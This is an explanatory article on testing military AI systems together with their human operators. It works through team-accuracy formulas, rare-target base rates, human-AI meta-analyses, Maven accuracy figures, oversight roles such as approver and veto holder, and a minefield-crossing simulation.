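# Human-Centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI Systems

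## What military test and evaluation is, and what human-centred testing adds

Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI means testing an AI system together with the people who will use it, to measure what people and software achieve together. It grew out of the much older practice of testing military equipment. Armed forces test almost everything they buy, using evidence from trials and measurements to judge whether the equipment does what its users need. AI systems go through the same process, but their developers usually report quality as a score for the software alone, which leaves out the analyst, pilot or gunner who has to act on the output.

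### Why armed forces test, and how

Unlike a truck, which an army can drive every day, much military equipment sits idle until a war and then meets an opponent who is trying to make it fail. The buyer therefore has little ordinary experience of how it performs and has to gain some through testing. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020) states that the purpose of testing is to acquire systems that help forces accomplish their missions. During acquisition, engineers and officials also use tests to learn how far the work has come and which risks remain.

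A fault also costs less to correct early than late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) cites an average of about 12 years for 79 major US programmes to deliver a first capability. Programme offices often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO thinks the tests mostly expose plans that were too optimistic from the start.

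Developmental testing happens during design and engineering. Contractors and government testers run it to find faults, trace their causes and check the product against the contract. Operational testing belongs to the government. Typical users take the system through realistic missions, and the question is whether it works for them. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions, which is to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". (Live-fire testing, which covers survivability and lethality, is a separate branch and matters little for software that labels video.)

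The statutory definition specifies "typical" users because an engineer who built the system knows how to avoid its faults. US rules therefore let a contractor's employees take part in an operational test only to the extent that they would take part in a real deployment, and federal law makes the director of operational testing independent of the officials who buy the equipment. GAO reports that the Secretary of Defense ordered the director's office in a May 2025 memorandum to cut civilian staff and drop any functions that are redundant or not required by statute. GAO also describes a November memorandum that calls for less test oversight across the department. Neither memorandum changes the statutory definition.

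Operational testers assess two properties, effectiveness and suitability. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) replaced the operational-testing rules of the 2020 instruction, and its companion, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers AI-enabled systems. The instruction defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which the unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in a contested environment, so the definition already includes the people in the unit. Operational suitability is the degree to which forces can put the system into field use and keep it there. Reliability, maintainability, safety, manpower, training and the human-system interface count towards it. A video tool that finds every tank can still be unsuitable if it takes a year to learn or if nobody can read its display at night.

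### What a model score measures

In an invented example, a drone films a stretch of countryside. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, labels each object in the video "vehicle" or "not a vehicle". An analyst then accepts or overturns each label.

Before anyone involves the analyst, the developers run the classifier on 1,000 objects whose identity they already know. Suppose 200 of these are vehicles, 800 are rocks, sheds and shadows, and the counts come out like this:

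| | Label: "vehicle" | Label: "not a vehicle" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a vehicle | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Really something else | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, or (160 + 740) / 1,000 = 90%. Precision is the share of the objects the classifier labels as vehicles that really are vehicles, or 160 / 220 = about 73%. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the classifier labels as vehicles, or 160 / 200 = 80%.

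Accuracy misleads when one category is rare. A program that labelled everything "not a vehicle" would score 80% here, but its recall would be zero because it would never find a vehicle. Raising recall also usually lowers precision, and vice versa. If the developers set the classifier to label objects "vehicle" on weaker evidence, it will find more of the vehicles but raise more false alarms. Which mistake is worse depends on the mission. A missed vehicle may be part of an ambush, and a shed labelled as a vehicle may end up on a target list.

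These scores also hold only for data like the test data. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee report for the Air Force, points out that measurements on a body of data are useful to a commander only if the data represent the conditions of deployment. Even with perfect data, the table does not account for the analyst, who handles the labels before the unit acts on them. The analyst may catch some of the 100 wrong labels and may overturn some of the 900 right ones.

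### Human systems integration

Long before AI, engineers learned from aircraft cockpits that equipment can work as designed and still lead its users to make mistakes. During the Second World War, American pilots kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. In 1943 Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, investigated the mishaps on the P-47, B-17 and B-25 and noticed that the two controls were side by side and nearly identical. On the C-47 transport the controls were farther apart and worked differently, and C-47 copilots never made the mistake. The wartime remedy was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of one control and a wedge on the end of the other. According to Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, the errors then stopped. Roscoe relied largely on recollection and correspondence, but the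 C-47 comparison is persuasive evidence by itself that cockpit design caused the mishaps recorded as pilot error.

Air Force psychologists then collected hundreds of reports of such errors. *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947) gathered 270 accounts from pilots who had misread their instruments, with the aim of redesigning the instruments. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied another 460 errors that involved operating controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). Fitts led the Psychology Branch that Wright Field set up in 1945. *50 Years of Human Engineering* (Green, Self and Ellifritt, 1995) describes the branch as the US military's first organisation for this kind of research. Psychologists at Cambridge had begun similar work on British aircraft and armoured vehicles in 1939.

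Human systems integration, which grew out of this work, is the practice of designing and testing technology together with the people, training and procedures it depends on. The US Army started its programme in the mid-1980s under the name MANPRINT, and its *Human Systems Integration* (2014) lists the aims as better performance of the total system, lower lifetime costs and less risk of losing or injuring soldiers. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction divides the field into seven domains: the fit between equipment and user, the number of people a system needs, the abilities they must bring, their training, their health and safety at work, their protection from attack, and the conditions they live in. In the drone example, these domains lead to fairly ordinary questions, such as how many analysts one video feed needs, what aptitude they must have, how long they take to train, and whether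 they can read the labels without losing sight of the picture underneath.

Practice has been less consistent than the definitions. A National Academies committee credits the Air Force with designing aircraft around their crews in the decades after Vietnam, where poor cockpits had limited performance. But in 2023 the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for measuring whether a system and its people fit together.

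### The operator as part of the system under test

Human systems integration aims to make equipment suit people. The proposal for AI goes further and tests the operator and the AI together, so the score reflects both the errors the operator catches and the ones they make. For the drone unit, the relevant score would be the share of objects labelled correctly after the analyst has finished. The National Academies suggest that the human and the AI together should do better than the human alone, the AI alone, or the previous version of the pair. They concede that this standard is hard to apply early on, when a new model often does worse than the system it is supposed to replace.

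AI makes this proposal somewhat urgent because it tends to leave people with the job of monitoring machines. Roscoe wrote that designers had come to prefer having machines monitor people, because people are bad at keeping watch. The drone analyst, however, has to monitor a machine that is usually right.

A human can also change the result by stopping the test. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the autonomous dogfighting programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The software easily beat a human pilot in simulation. In a real aircraft, with a test pilot aboard who could switch it off, the manoeuvres that had excited its developers were often the ones that made the pilot end the test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports this as one researcher's account, not a measured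 result. Wallin concluded that developers should involve operators well before operational testing.

US law already required testing with typical users, and effectiveness was already judged for the unit equipped with the system. The proposal mainly changes which measurements people treat as the result and when operators first take part. The rules lag behind on when operators take part. The 2020 instruction did require developmental tests in which actual operators worked through whole tasks, but this requirement was in its provisions for defence business systems, such as administrative software. GAO found that policy for the two acquisition routes that account for most US weapons spending largely failed to require early involvement of testers or continuing feedback from users.

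### The Seoul session

The term "human-centred test and evaluation", as applied to military AI, comes from a session at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the five speakers' arguments and the audience's responses. It contains expert views but no trial data.

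David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argued for redefining the "system" to include every person whose actions affect its performance. He said designers often assume that a human will correct the machine's errors, and testers do not check this assumption effectively. They also tend to ignore cases where a human overrules a machine that was right. The session's background text adds that an algorithm with 95% reliability may perform worse in use than one with 90% if people struggle to compensate for its failures. Helmer said a practical obstacle is that an AI system needs very many test cases but a person can work through only a few, and nobody has demonstrated a solution. He did not think AI had changed the goals of testing, and many of these problems already exist for older systems.

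Michael Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that if the user is accountable for what the system does, a test must cover the user's training, understanding of the system and real ability to intervene. He wanted tests repeated when the context changes, in theatre if necessary, and the results given to the people who decide on the system's use.

S. Kate Conroy of Queensland University of Technology read the summit's Blueprint for Action as a reason to test with operators. Human factors researchers already have methods for this, such as eye tracking and self-reports of fatigue or overload, but she argued that testers must adapt them to systems that keep changing after deployment.

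Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army doubted that traditional military assurance, which tends to prescribe inputs, suits software that behaves unpredictably. He preferred to judge outcomes and to treat algorithms as tools that extend human capacity, and he wanted more sharing of performance data to build confidence. Manoj Harjani of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore said that arguments over a standard can turn into political arguments over who wrote it, and that within each armed force the winning interest group's preferred practice will survive. He thought full agreement between countries was unrealistic.

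About a fifth of the audience had testing as their core work. The others came from law, diplomacy, arms control, defence policy and similar fields. Helmer and colleagues sort their opinions on what the phrase covers into four groups, without giving vote counts:

| Opinion in the room | Proposed content of human-centred testing |
|---|---|
| More than half agreed, few dissented | Testing with operators in the intended context before use; judging effectiveness with operators; compliance with international humanitarian law |
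| More agreed than dissented | Human feedback that drives updates; assessing human impacts for risk management; human factors in buying decisions; design that augments human decisions; design that improves human agency |
| Even | Design for operator wellbeing; drawing requirements from stakeholders' values; design that reduces human biases |
| More dissented than agreed | Measuring human performance with AI-enabled systems; giving priority to reducing unintended harms; design for just outcomes |

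The bottom row is odd because the same audience accepted judging how effective a system is with operators, which requires measuring something about how the operators perform. Perhaps some people thought the row meant grading individual soldiers. Helmer and colleagues offer no explanation, and one audience's response, reported without counts, is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks. It does suggest that people who accept the phrase can still disagree about what work it involves.

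### Three meanings of "human-centred"

"Human-centred testing" can refer to three different activities, and separating them makes much of that disagreement easier to follow. The first is testing with humans, which puts operators into the trial and measures what they and the AI achieve together. The second is testing the system's effects on humans, such as whether it exhausts its operators or harms civilians. The third is testing whether humans stay in charge, which means checking that the person responsible can notice that something is wrong, understand enough to decide, and stop the system in time.

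A system can pass on one measure and fail on another. Suppose the drone analyst accepts every label, all day. If the classifier is good enough, the joint results may look fine even though no person is controlling the outcome. Now suppose another analyst checks every frame for twelve hours. This analyst catches nearly every error and keeps firm control of the outcome, but is unfit for duty the next morning.

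The sections below mainly cover testing with humans and testing whether humans stay in charge. They also cover effects on operators that alter performance, such as fatigue.

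## Why a model's accuracy does not predict the result with an operator

The Seoul session gave no worked example for its claim that a 95% reliable AI may do worse in use than a 90% reliable one, and Helmer and colleagues call capturing this trade-off an open problem. But the arithmetic is fairly simple, and it shows which numbers a tester needs besides the model's accuracy.

### Team accuracy

The drone classifier has only two labels, so overturning a wrong label makes it right and overturning a right label makes it wrong. The share of labels that are right once the analyst has finished, S, then depends on three quantities:

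- *a* is the model's accuracy.
- *c*, the correction rate, is the share of the wrong labels that the analyst overturns.
- *o*, the wrongful override rate, is the share of the right labels that the analyst overturns.

The analyst leaves alone a share 1 − o of the labels that were right to begin with, and these make up a(1 − o) of the total. The analyst also repairs a share c of the wrong labels, which adds (1 − a)c. Together:

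S = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c = a + (1 − a)c − a·o

Team accuracy is the model's accuracy, plus the errors the analyst corrects, minus the errors the analyst introduces. The table shows this calculation for two invented models that each label 10,000 objects.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy (a) | 95% | 90% |
| Correction rate (c) | 10% | 70% |
| Wrongful override rate (o) | 3% | 1% |
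| Right labels before the analyst | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Wrong labels the analyst corrects | 50 | 700 |
| Right labels the analyst spoils | 285 | 90 |
| Right labels at the end | 9,265 | 9,610 |
| Team accuracy (S) | 92.7% | 96.1% |

On its own, model A is five points more accurate than model B, but it is more than three points less accurate when each works with its analyst. The analysts' behaviour accounts for the whole reversal. If both analysts corrected the same share of wrong labels (c) and overturned the same share of correct ones (o), the better model would give the better team, as long as c and o added up to less than 100%. Model A's team would reach 97.6% if its analyst had the same c and o as model B's. With o at 1%, model B's team would be more accurate only if the correction rate on model A fell below 41%.

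c could fall that far for ordinary reasons. Suppose developers improve model B from 90% to 95% by removing the 500 easiest of its 1,000 errors, such as haystacks that no person would take for a truck. The analyst was already correcting all 500. Of the 700 errors the analyst used to correct, only 200 remain, so c drops from 70% to 40% although the analyst is as careful as before. The team ends up with 9,605 correct labels, five fewer than with the old model, even though the model's accuracy has risen by five points.

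### When an operator improves the result

An operator improves on the model alone when the corrections outnumber the wrongful overrides, (1 − a)c > a·o. Dividing both sides gives the break-even condition:

c / o > a / (1 − a)

For a model with 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 9, so to improve the result the analyst must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one. This threshold rises to 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99%. Model B's analyst has a ratio of 70, well above the threshold for that model, while Model A's analyst has a ratio of 3.3, which is too low, and makes the result worse.

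As models improve, it gets harder for an analyst to correct more labels than they wrongly overturn, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct labels to change by mistake. If a model is right 99% of the time, even an analyst who caught every error would lower the team's accuracy by overturning slightly more than 1% of the correct labels. Adding a person to check a very good model therefore does not guarantee better labels, although a unit may want one for other reasons, such as accountability.

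The condition only compares the team with the model. To find out whether the model helps the analyst, a tester has to compare S with the accuracy the analyst would reach without AI. Making both comparisons requires measuring the analyst alone, the model alone and the two together.

### What the formula omits

The formula holds for any set of labels for which testers have counted c and o, but it predicts the result for the next set only if the analyst and the errors stay much the same.

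Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Model A's analyst corrects 50 labels but makes 285 correct ones wrong, so accuracy falls. Suppose, though, that the 50 were sheds that would otherwise have gone on a target list, and the 285 were objects that the drone had to film again. If wrongly targeting a shed is more than 5.7 times (285 / 50) as bad as a second pass, the analyst is still worth having.

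The formula also leaves out time. If the analyst checks only half the labels before the unit must act, the analyst's net effect, good or bad, is roughly halved, and the unchecked labels keep the model's own accuracy. To save time, some units might also show the analyst only the objects that the classifier has labelled "vehicle". The analyst would then never see the missed vehicles, which made up 40 of the classifier's 100 errors in the developers' test, and so could correct at most 60% of the errors.

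Finally, operators may stop checking the model's outputs. c and o then drop towards zero, and S returns to the model's accuracy. Model A's team would improve from 92.7% to 95% if its analyst accepted every output. A tester who measured only S might conclude that the analyst was doing better, even though the unit had lost its only check on the model.

Something like this may already happen in practice. Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that uses AI to find objects in drone video and other imagery. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, repeats one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check its output is eroding. Neither the officer's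 remark nor Manson's judgement comes with a count of how many wrong outputs anyone accepted.

### Rare targets

In the developers' test, one object in five was a vehicle. In real footage the objects that matter may be far rarer, which makes any given alarm less likely to be correct. Suppose the drone unit gets a new classifier that flags hostile vehicles, and that one vehicle in 1,000 is hostile. The classifier flags 95% of hostile vehicles (its recall) and 5% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

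| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

If a classifier screens 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile, and it detects 95% of the hostile vehicles and raises false alarms on 5% of the others, its accuracy is 95%, but only 95 of its 5,090 alarms (about 1.9%) are true. If one vehicle in five were hostile, the same recall and false alarm rate would make 83% of the alarms true, so a test set with many targets can make alarms seem much more reliable than they will be for analysts. To make even half the alarms true when one vehicle in 1,000 is hostile, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

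An analyst who works through these alarms sees about 53 false ones for every true one, and will soon learn that dismissing an alarm is nearly always correct. This very likely affects how carefully the analyst checks the next one. Hostile vehicles are even rarer among those without an alarm, at about one in 19,000. The analyst therefore has good reason to skim the alarms and ignore the other vehicles. Evaluators cannot use these figures to determine how quickly attention declines, nor can they measure it in a trial where half the vehicles are hostile.

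Team accuracy hides the problem. An analyst who dismisses every alarm without looking overturns all 4,995 false alarms, so c is 99.9%. The analyst also overturns the 95 true alarms, but these are only 0.1% of the model's 95,000 right outputs, so o is 0.1%. Team accuracy is 99.9%, even though the unit has found no hostile vehicles. For rare targets, testers therefore need to report separately how many hostile vehicles the team found and how many harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

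A system with a high share of false alarms can still be useful. Special operators in Somalia found Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them. Kraus writes that the operators later found some use for the software, even though more than half of its detections were wrong. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A unit might reasonably accept many false alarms in exchange for a detection like that, provided someone still checks the alarms.

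### What experiments with people and AI have found

An operator can make a good model's results worse. The largest body of evidence on how often this happens comes from experiments with people such as doctors, students and online workers. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their method in advance, searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so the 74 papers yielded 370 comparisons.

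The experiments used different scores, so the analysis converts each difference into Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. A positive g means that the combination did better. By convention, values around 0.2 are small and values around 0.5 are medium.

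Compared with people working alone, the combinations did clearly better, with an average g of 0.64. Compared with whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, they did worse:

| Comparisons included | Average g against the better of human or AI alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing between set options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
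| Creation tasks (open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than human alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The drone unit's work of accepting or overturning labels is a decision task, so it belongs to the group with the less encouraging results. The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although the difference between decision and creation tasks is statistically significant. The average human-AI pair in these experiments would fail the National Academies' standard that the pair should perform better than either the human or the AI alone.

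One set of experiments in the collection came close to directly testing whether a model's accuracy predicts the result with an operator. The researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the task. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. When they had to classify pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%, which was 21 points higher than the combined score on the hotel reviews.

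The formula implies that participants overturned at least 5% of the AI's right answers about reviews, since accuracy fell from 73% to 69%. They must also have corrected at least 63% of its wrong answers about birds, since accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain the last two rows of the table.

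The average is a poor forecast for any particular system, because nearly all the variation between the results (97.7%) reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. The researchers also note that the set-ups chosen for study may not resemble those in use. They accept that comparing the team with the human alone is the appropriate measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and they recommend scores that weight errors by their expected cost. Both points apply to much military work.

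A more fundamental objection is that participants in most of these studies had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the same 74 studies and reports that the typical one had a single session, a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 studies included conditions with feedback. The average g was 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 without feedback, but neither figure was reliably different from zero. The difference was larger where the AI explained its output, with an average g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

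These results are suggestive, but no study in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Berger and colleagues say that such experiments are needed before anyone can conclude that feedback causes the improvement. If it does, tests on untrained participants will understate how well human-AI teams can perform. A training course can give the drone analyst the right answer after every label, but on a real mission the drone moves on and the analyst may never learn whether the object behind the barn was a truck.

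The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, but its pattern has so far held for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using an almost entirely separate set of 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task tended to do better, but other features of those studies may explain this, so the researchers treat it as a lead for future experiments.

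AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this newer analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They also excluded simple predictive models and shallow classifiers, so the 2024 analysis is the closer match for a program that labels vehicles. Of the newer analysis's 1,955 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone, only 171 also had a score for the AI alone. The rest can't show whether people improved on the AI or made its results worse.

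### The Maven comparison

Public figures for the Maven targeting system give separate accuracy scores for the AI and for human analysts, but none for the two working together. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the most recent publicly available test data show that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects with 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts.

The figures are hard to trace. War on the Rocks attributes both to evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, but doesn't describe the objects, the number of images or how long the analysts had. The Corps was also closely involved in building the system. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Corps used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System, the platform on which soldiers see Maven's output.

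The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives a narrower version of the 60% figure, saying that Maven could reportedly identify a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. If that is the same measurement, the 60% is probably recall. Recall does not measure false alarms, so nobody could work out from it how many of Maven's alarms are true.

The analysts' 24-point lead over Maven may be a fair summary of two separate tests, but it doesn't describe how people use the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the platform lets users validate labels produced by Maven's other AI systems. The score that matters in use is the accuracy of the labels after this validation.

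The two published scores barely constrain that figure. Out of 100 objects, the analyst gets 16 wrong and Maven gets 40 wrong. Assuming the team always settles on one of their two answers, its score depends on which answer it picks and how much their errors overlap. If they never get the same object wrong, the team could score anywhere from 44%, by always picking the worse answer, to 100%, by always picking the better one. If Maven also misses all 16 objects that the analyst misses, the range is 60% to 84%. The published scores fit either case because they don't show how often the analyst and Maven are wrong about the same objects.

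By the formula, with Maven's accuracy at 60%, an analyst improves on Maven alone if they are more than one and a half times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one, and almost any competent analyst should manage that. It is much less certain that Maven improves on the analyst. If analysts overturned 5% of Maven's right labels, they would have to correct more than two-thirds of its wrong ones to get back to the 84% they reached without it. The rates at which analysts overturn right and wrong labels have not been published alongside the two scores.

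The experiments offer some grounds for optimism, since people who were better than the AI usually gained from working with it. But the scores are two years old, and according to War on the Rocks, no one outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed, widened or reversed. If Maven is now better than the analysts, the same experiments would suggest that analysts working with Maven do worse than Maven alone. To find out, the Corps would have to give its analysts the same imagery with Maven's labels on the screen and record which labels they accept or overturn.

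## Defining what is tested: tasks, roles, users and conditions

Before running a trial of Maven with its analysts, testers would have to decide which analysts take part, how long they have already been on shift, what footage they see and what happens to a label that nobody has time to check. Each choice can change the score, so the score applies only to the set-up that produced it. It makes sense to begin with the tasks, because they determine whom to recruit and which conditions matter.

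### Dividing the work

Function allocation is the written division of a task's work, authority and responsibility between people and machines. Designers have traditionally based it on what humans and machines are each good at, according to *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024). On that basis, the drone unit's classifier would sort thousands of objects and the analyst would judge the results. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't settle who handles work that suits neither, or who answers for mistakes.

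A fuller allocation records who or what is assigned to each step, whether they can do it with the time and information they will have, and who is accountable if it goes wrong. Software cannot be held accountable, so a person must be named even for the steps it carries out. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wants test strategies to require such an allocation from every programme, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The allocation would form part of the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for its use.

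A first draft for the drone unit might look like this:

| Step | Assigned | Able? | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the area to film | Drone crew | Yes, while the radio link works | Mission commander |
| Label each object | Classifier | On terrain like its test data | Officer who approved the classifier for this mission |
| Accept or overturn each label | Analyst | At up to 15 labels a minute | Analyst |
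| Spot vehicles that have no label | Nobody | The analyst could, given time | Unclear |
| Notice that the classifier is getting worse | Nobody | The analyst sees labels but no error rate | Unclear |
| Report vehicles to the unit | Analyst | Yes | Analyst |
| Decide what to do about them | Mission commander | If the report says how sure the analyst is | Mission commander |

Two rows have no owner. Camouflage may hide a truck so well that the software never picks it out as an object, and the classifier may get worse in snow. Both problems will probably fall to the analyst, who is the only person watching the screen. Leftover tasks often arise this way, because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human, whether or not it adds up to a sensible job. The leftovers also tend to be the hard cases, and an analyst who no longer sorts the easy ones may get less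 practice for the hard ones.

Monitoring the classifier is also a new task, which analysts did not have when they labelled the video themselves. Suppose 12 objects appear each minute and the analyst needs four seconds to check each label. Checking takes 48 seconds, which leaves 12 seconds a minute to search the unlabelled ground, look for signs that the classifier is failing and write reports. Those 12 seconds are the time left after the designers planned everything else, not an amount they chose. At 15 objects a minute, checking takes the whole minute.

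A better screen won't help if no person could do the job. The unit could add a second analyst to search the unlabelled ground, or ask the developers to check a sample of labels every day. Either change alters the system under test, so it has to be made before the trial.

### One policy, several jobs

Designers can build quite different jobs around the requirement that "a human must approve". Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) found in *Preposition Salad* that academics, governments and companies use phrases such as "human-in-the-loop" inconsistently, which leaves the intended kind of oversight unclear. Their *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) separates policy, architecture and design. A policy might require that a human have supervisory authority over any AI decision to use deadly force. The architecture sets out who does which task and how the person and the AI relate.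 The design specifies details such as what the screen shows.

Four of the roles in their scheme would give the drone analyst noticeably different work:

| Role | What the AI does | What the analyst does | If the analyst does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Proposes one report | Accepts or rejects it | Nothing reaches the unit |
| Selector | Proposes several reports, such as "one truck" or "two trucks" | Picks one | Nothing reaches the unit |
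| Veto holder | Announces a report and sends it ten seconds later | May cancel it before it goes | The report reaches the unit |
| Supervisor | Sends reports continuously | Watches, and may step in or switch it off | Every report reaches the unit |

Read strictly, the policy allows only the approver and the selector, because both have to act before anything happens. An officer who counts silence as approval could argue that it also allows the veto holder, and a policy that requires only supervisory authority allows all four roles.

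The difference matters most when the analyst is busy. Suppose the classifier produces 100 reports, 90% of them correct, and the analyst has time for 60. With an approver, the unit receives up to 60 checked reports and the other 40 wait. With a veto holder, the unchecked 40 go out as well, and about four of them are wrong. A tester who measured only accuracy would prefer the approver, and one who measured only speed would prefer the veto holder. (Whether an approver really catches the errors in those 60 needs its own test.)

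Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reach a similar view using the theory of computation. They distinguish three set-ups: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and close interaction between human and AI throughout. They argue that safety and legal status vary greatly between these set-ups, although people call all of them "human-in-the-loop".

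A person can also have a role that doesn't involve approving. Singh's doctoral dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, groups the possible roles into oversight, delegation and teaming. An overseer chooses when to step in. In delegation, one party acts only after the other hands it a task, and in teaming both have to act. The AI can take either side, so it might oversee the analyst and query a label that the analyst has overturned.

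*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a commander who states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry it out. Most of the human judgement then comes before the vehicle moves. Testers would therefore do better to check whether the vehicle stayed within the commander's limits and whether the orders conveyed what the commander meant. They would learn almost nothing about such a system by counting how often people overturned its outputs.

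### The minefield simulation

Singh and Szajnfarber built a simulation to compare these roles on one job. An uncrewed ground vehicle must cross a mined area along a network of roads. A drone films the road ahead, and a human or an AI classifies the footage as clear or not clear. A human or an AI then chooses the next road, a task the researchers call routing. These steps repeat until the vehicle arrives. The vehicle cannot turn back, and a mine on its road delays it because someone has to remove the mine. The simulation measures performance by the average crossing time and risk by the number of mines the vehicle encounters.

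The problem came from a challenge that the US Army's Armaments Center sponsored through the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university centre that works for the Pentagon. In *Trusted AI SE*, Cornejo, Salado and colleagues, who also took part, describe the aim as making a reliable intelligent system out of unreliable components.

Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* gives figures for an earlier and simpler version. The AI takes one minute to assess a stretch of road, but its accuracy varies widely with the terrain. A human expert is more consistent but takes 30 minutes. The vehicle takes 20 minutes per stretch, plus 40 if it meets a mine. When the AI and the expert are combined, a human approver spends five minutes reviewing the AI's confidence and sends the expert any case where it is no better than chance.

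| | AI alone | Human and AI | Humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average crossing time | 75.6 min | 101.8 min | 212 min |
| Average mines hit | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are rough. Another slide gives 137 minutes for humans alone, and the reported results for AI alone (one mine hit in 18.4% of runs, two in 1.6%) average 0.22 hits per run, lower than the table's 0.26. The approver adds about 26 minutes per crossing and prevents roughly one mine hit every four crossings, so each hit avoided adds 100 to 120 minutes, even after subtracting the time saved by not having to clear the mine. The AI would therefore do better alone if mines only caused delay, but the approver is worth having if a mine can also wreck the vehicle or kill someone.

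The September 2025 version compared many more allocations, and varied the size of the map, the terrain, the density of mines and the confidence of both human and AI. In one allocation, human and AI split the classification by terrain. In another, the AI could overrule the human if its confidence was at least ten percentage points higher. Simple rules stood in for the people:

| Simulated human | Task | Rule |
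|---|---|---|
| Approver | Classification | Demands less confidence from the AI after each correct decision, and 20% more after a mine |
| Person who can delegate to the AI | Classification | Grows more suspicious with each "clear" result in a row |
| Approver | Routing | May swap in a safer route if it takes up to 15% longer than the shortest |
| Veto holder | Routing | May reject the AI's fastest road if the next fastest has terrain that the AI classifies more reliably |
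| Person to whom the AI delegates | Routing | Chooses when roads differ by less than ten minutes |
| Commander | Routing | Tells the AI to be cautious or aggressive |

Singh and Szajnfarber analysed the results with ANOVA, a statistical test that compares the differences between groups with the spread within each group. The allocation, the environment and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects. The interaction means that the effect of an allocation depends on the environment, so the best allocation on one map may be a poor one on another. When the researchers enlarged the map but kept the mine density and confidence levels the same, the relative performance of some allocations changed considerably.

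Some teams' results also fell outside the range set by the human-only and AI-only versions, so a tester who measures the human and the AI separately cannot assume the team's result will be between theirs.

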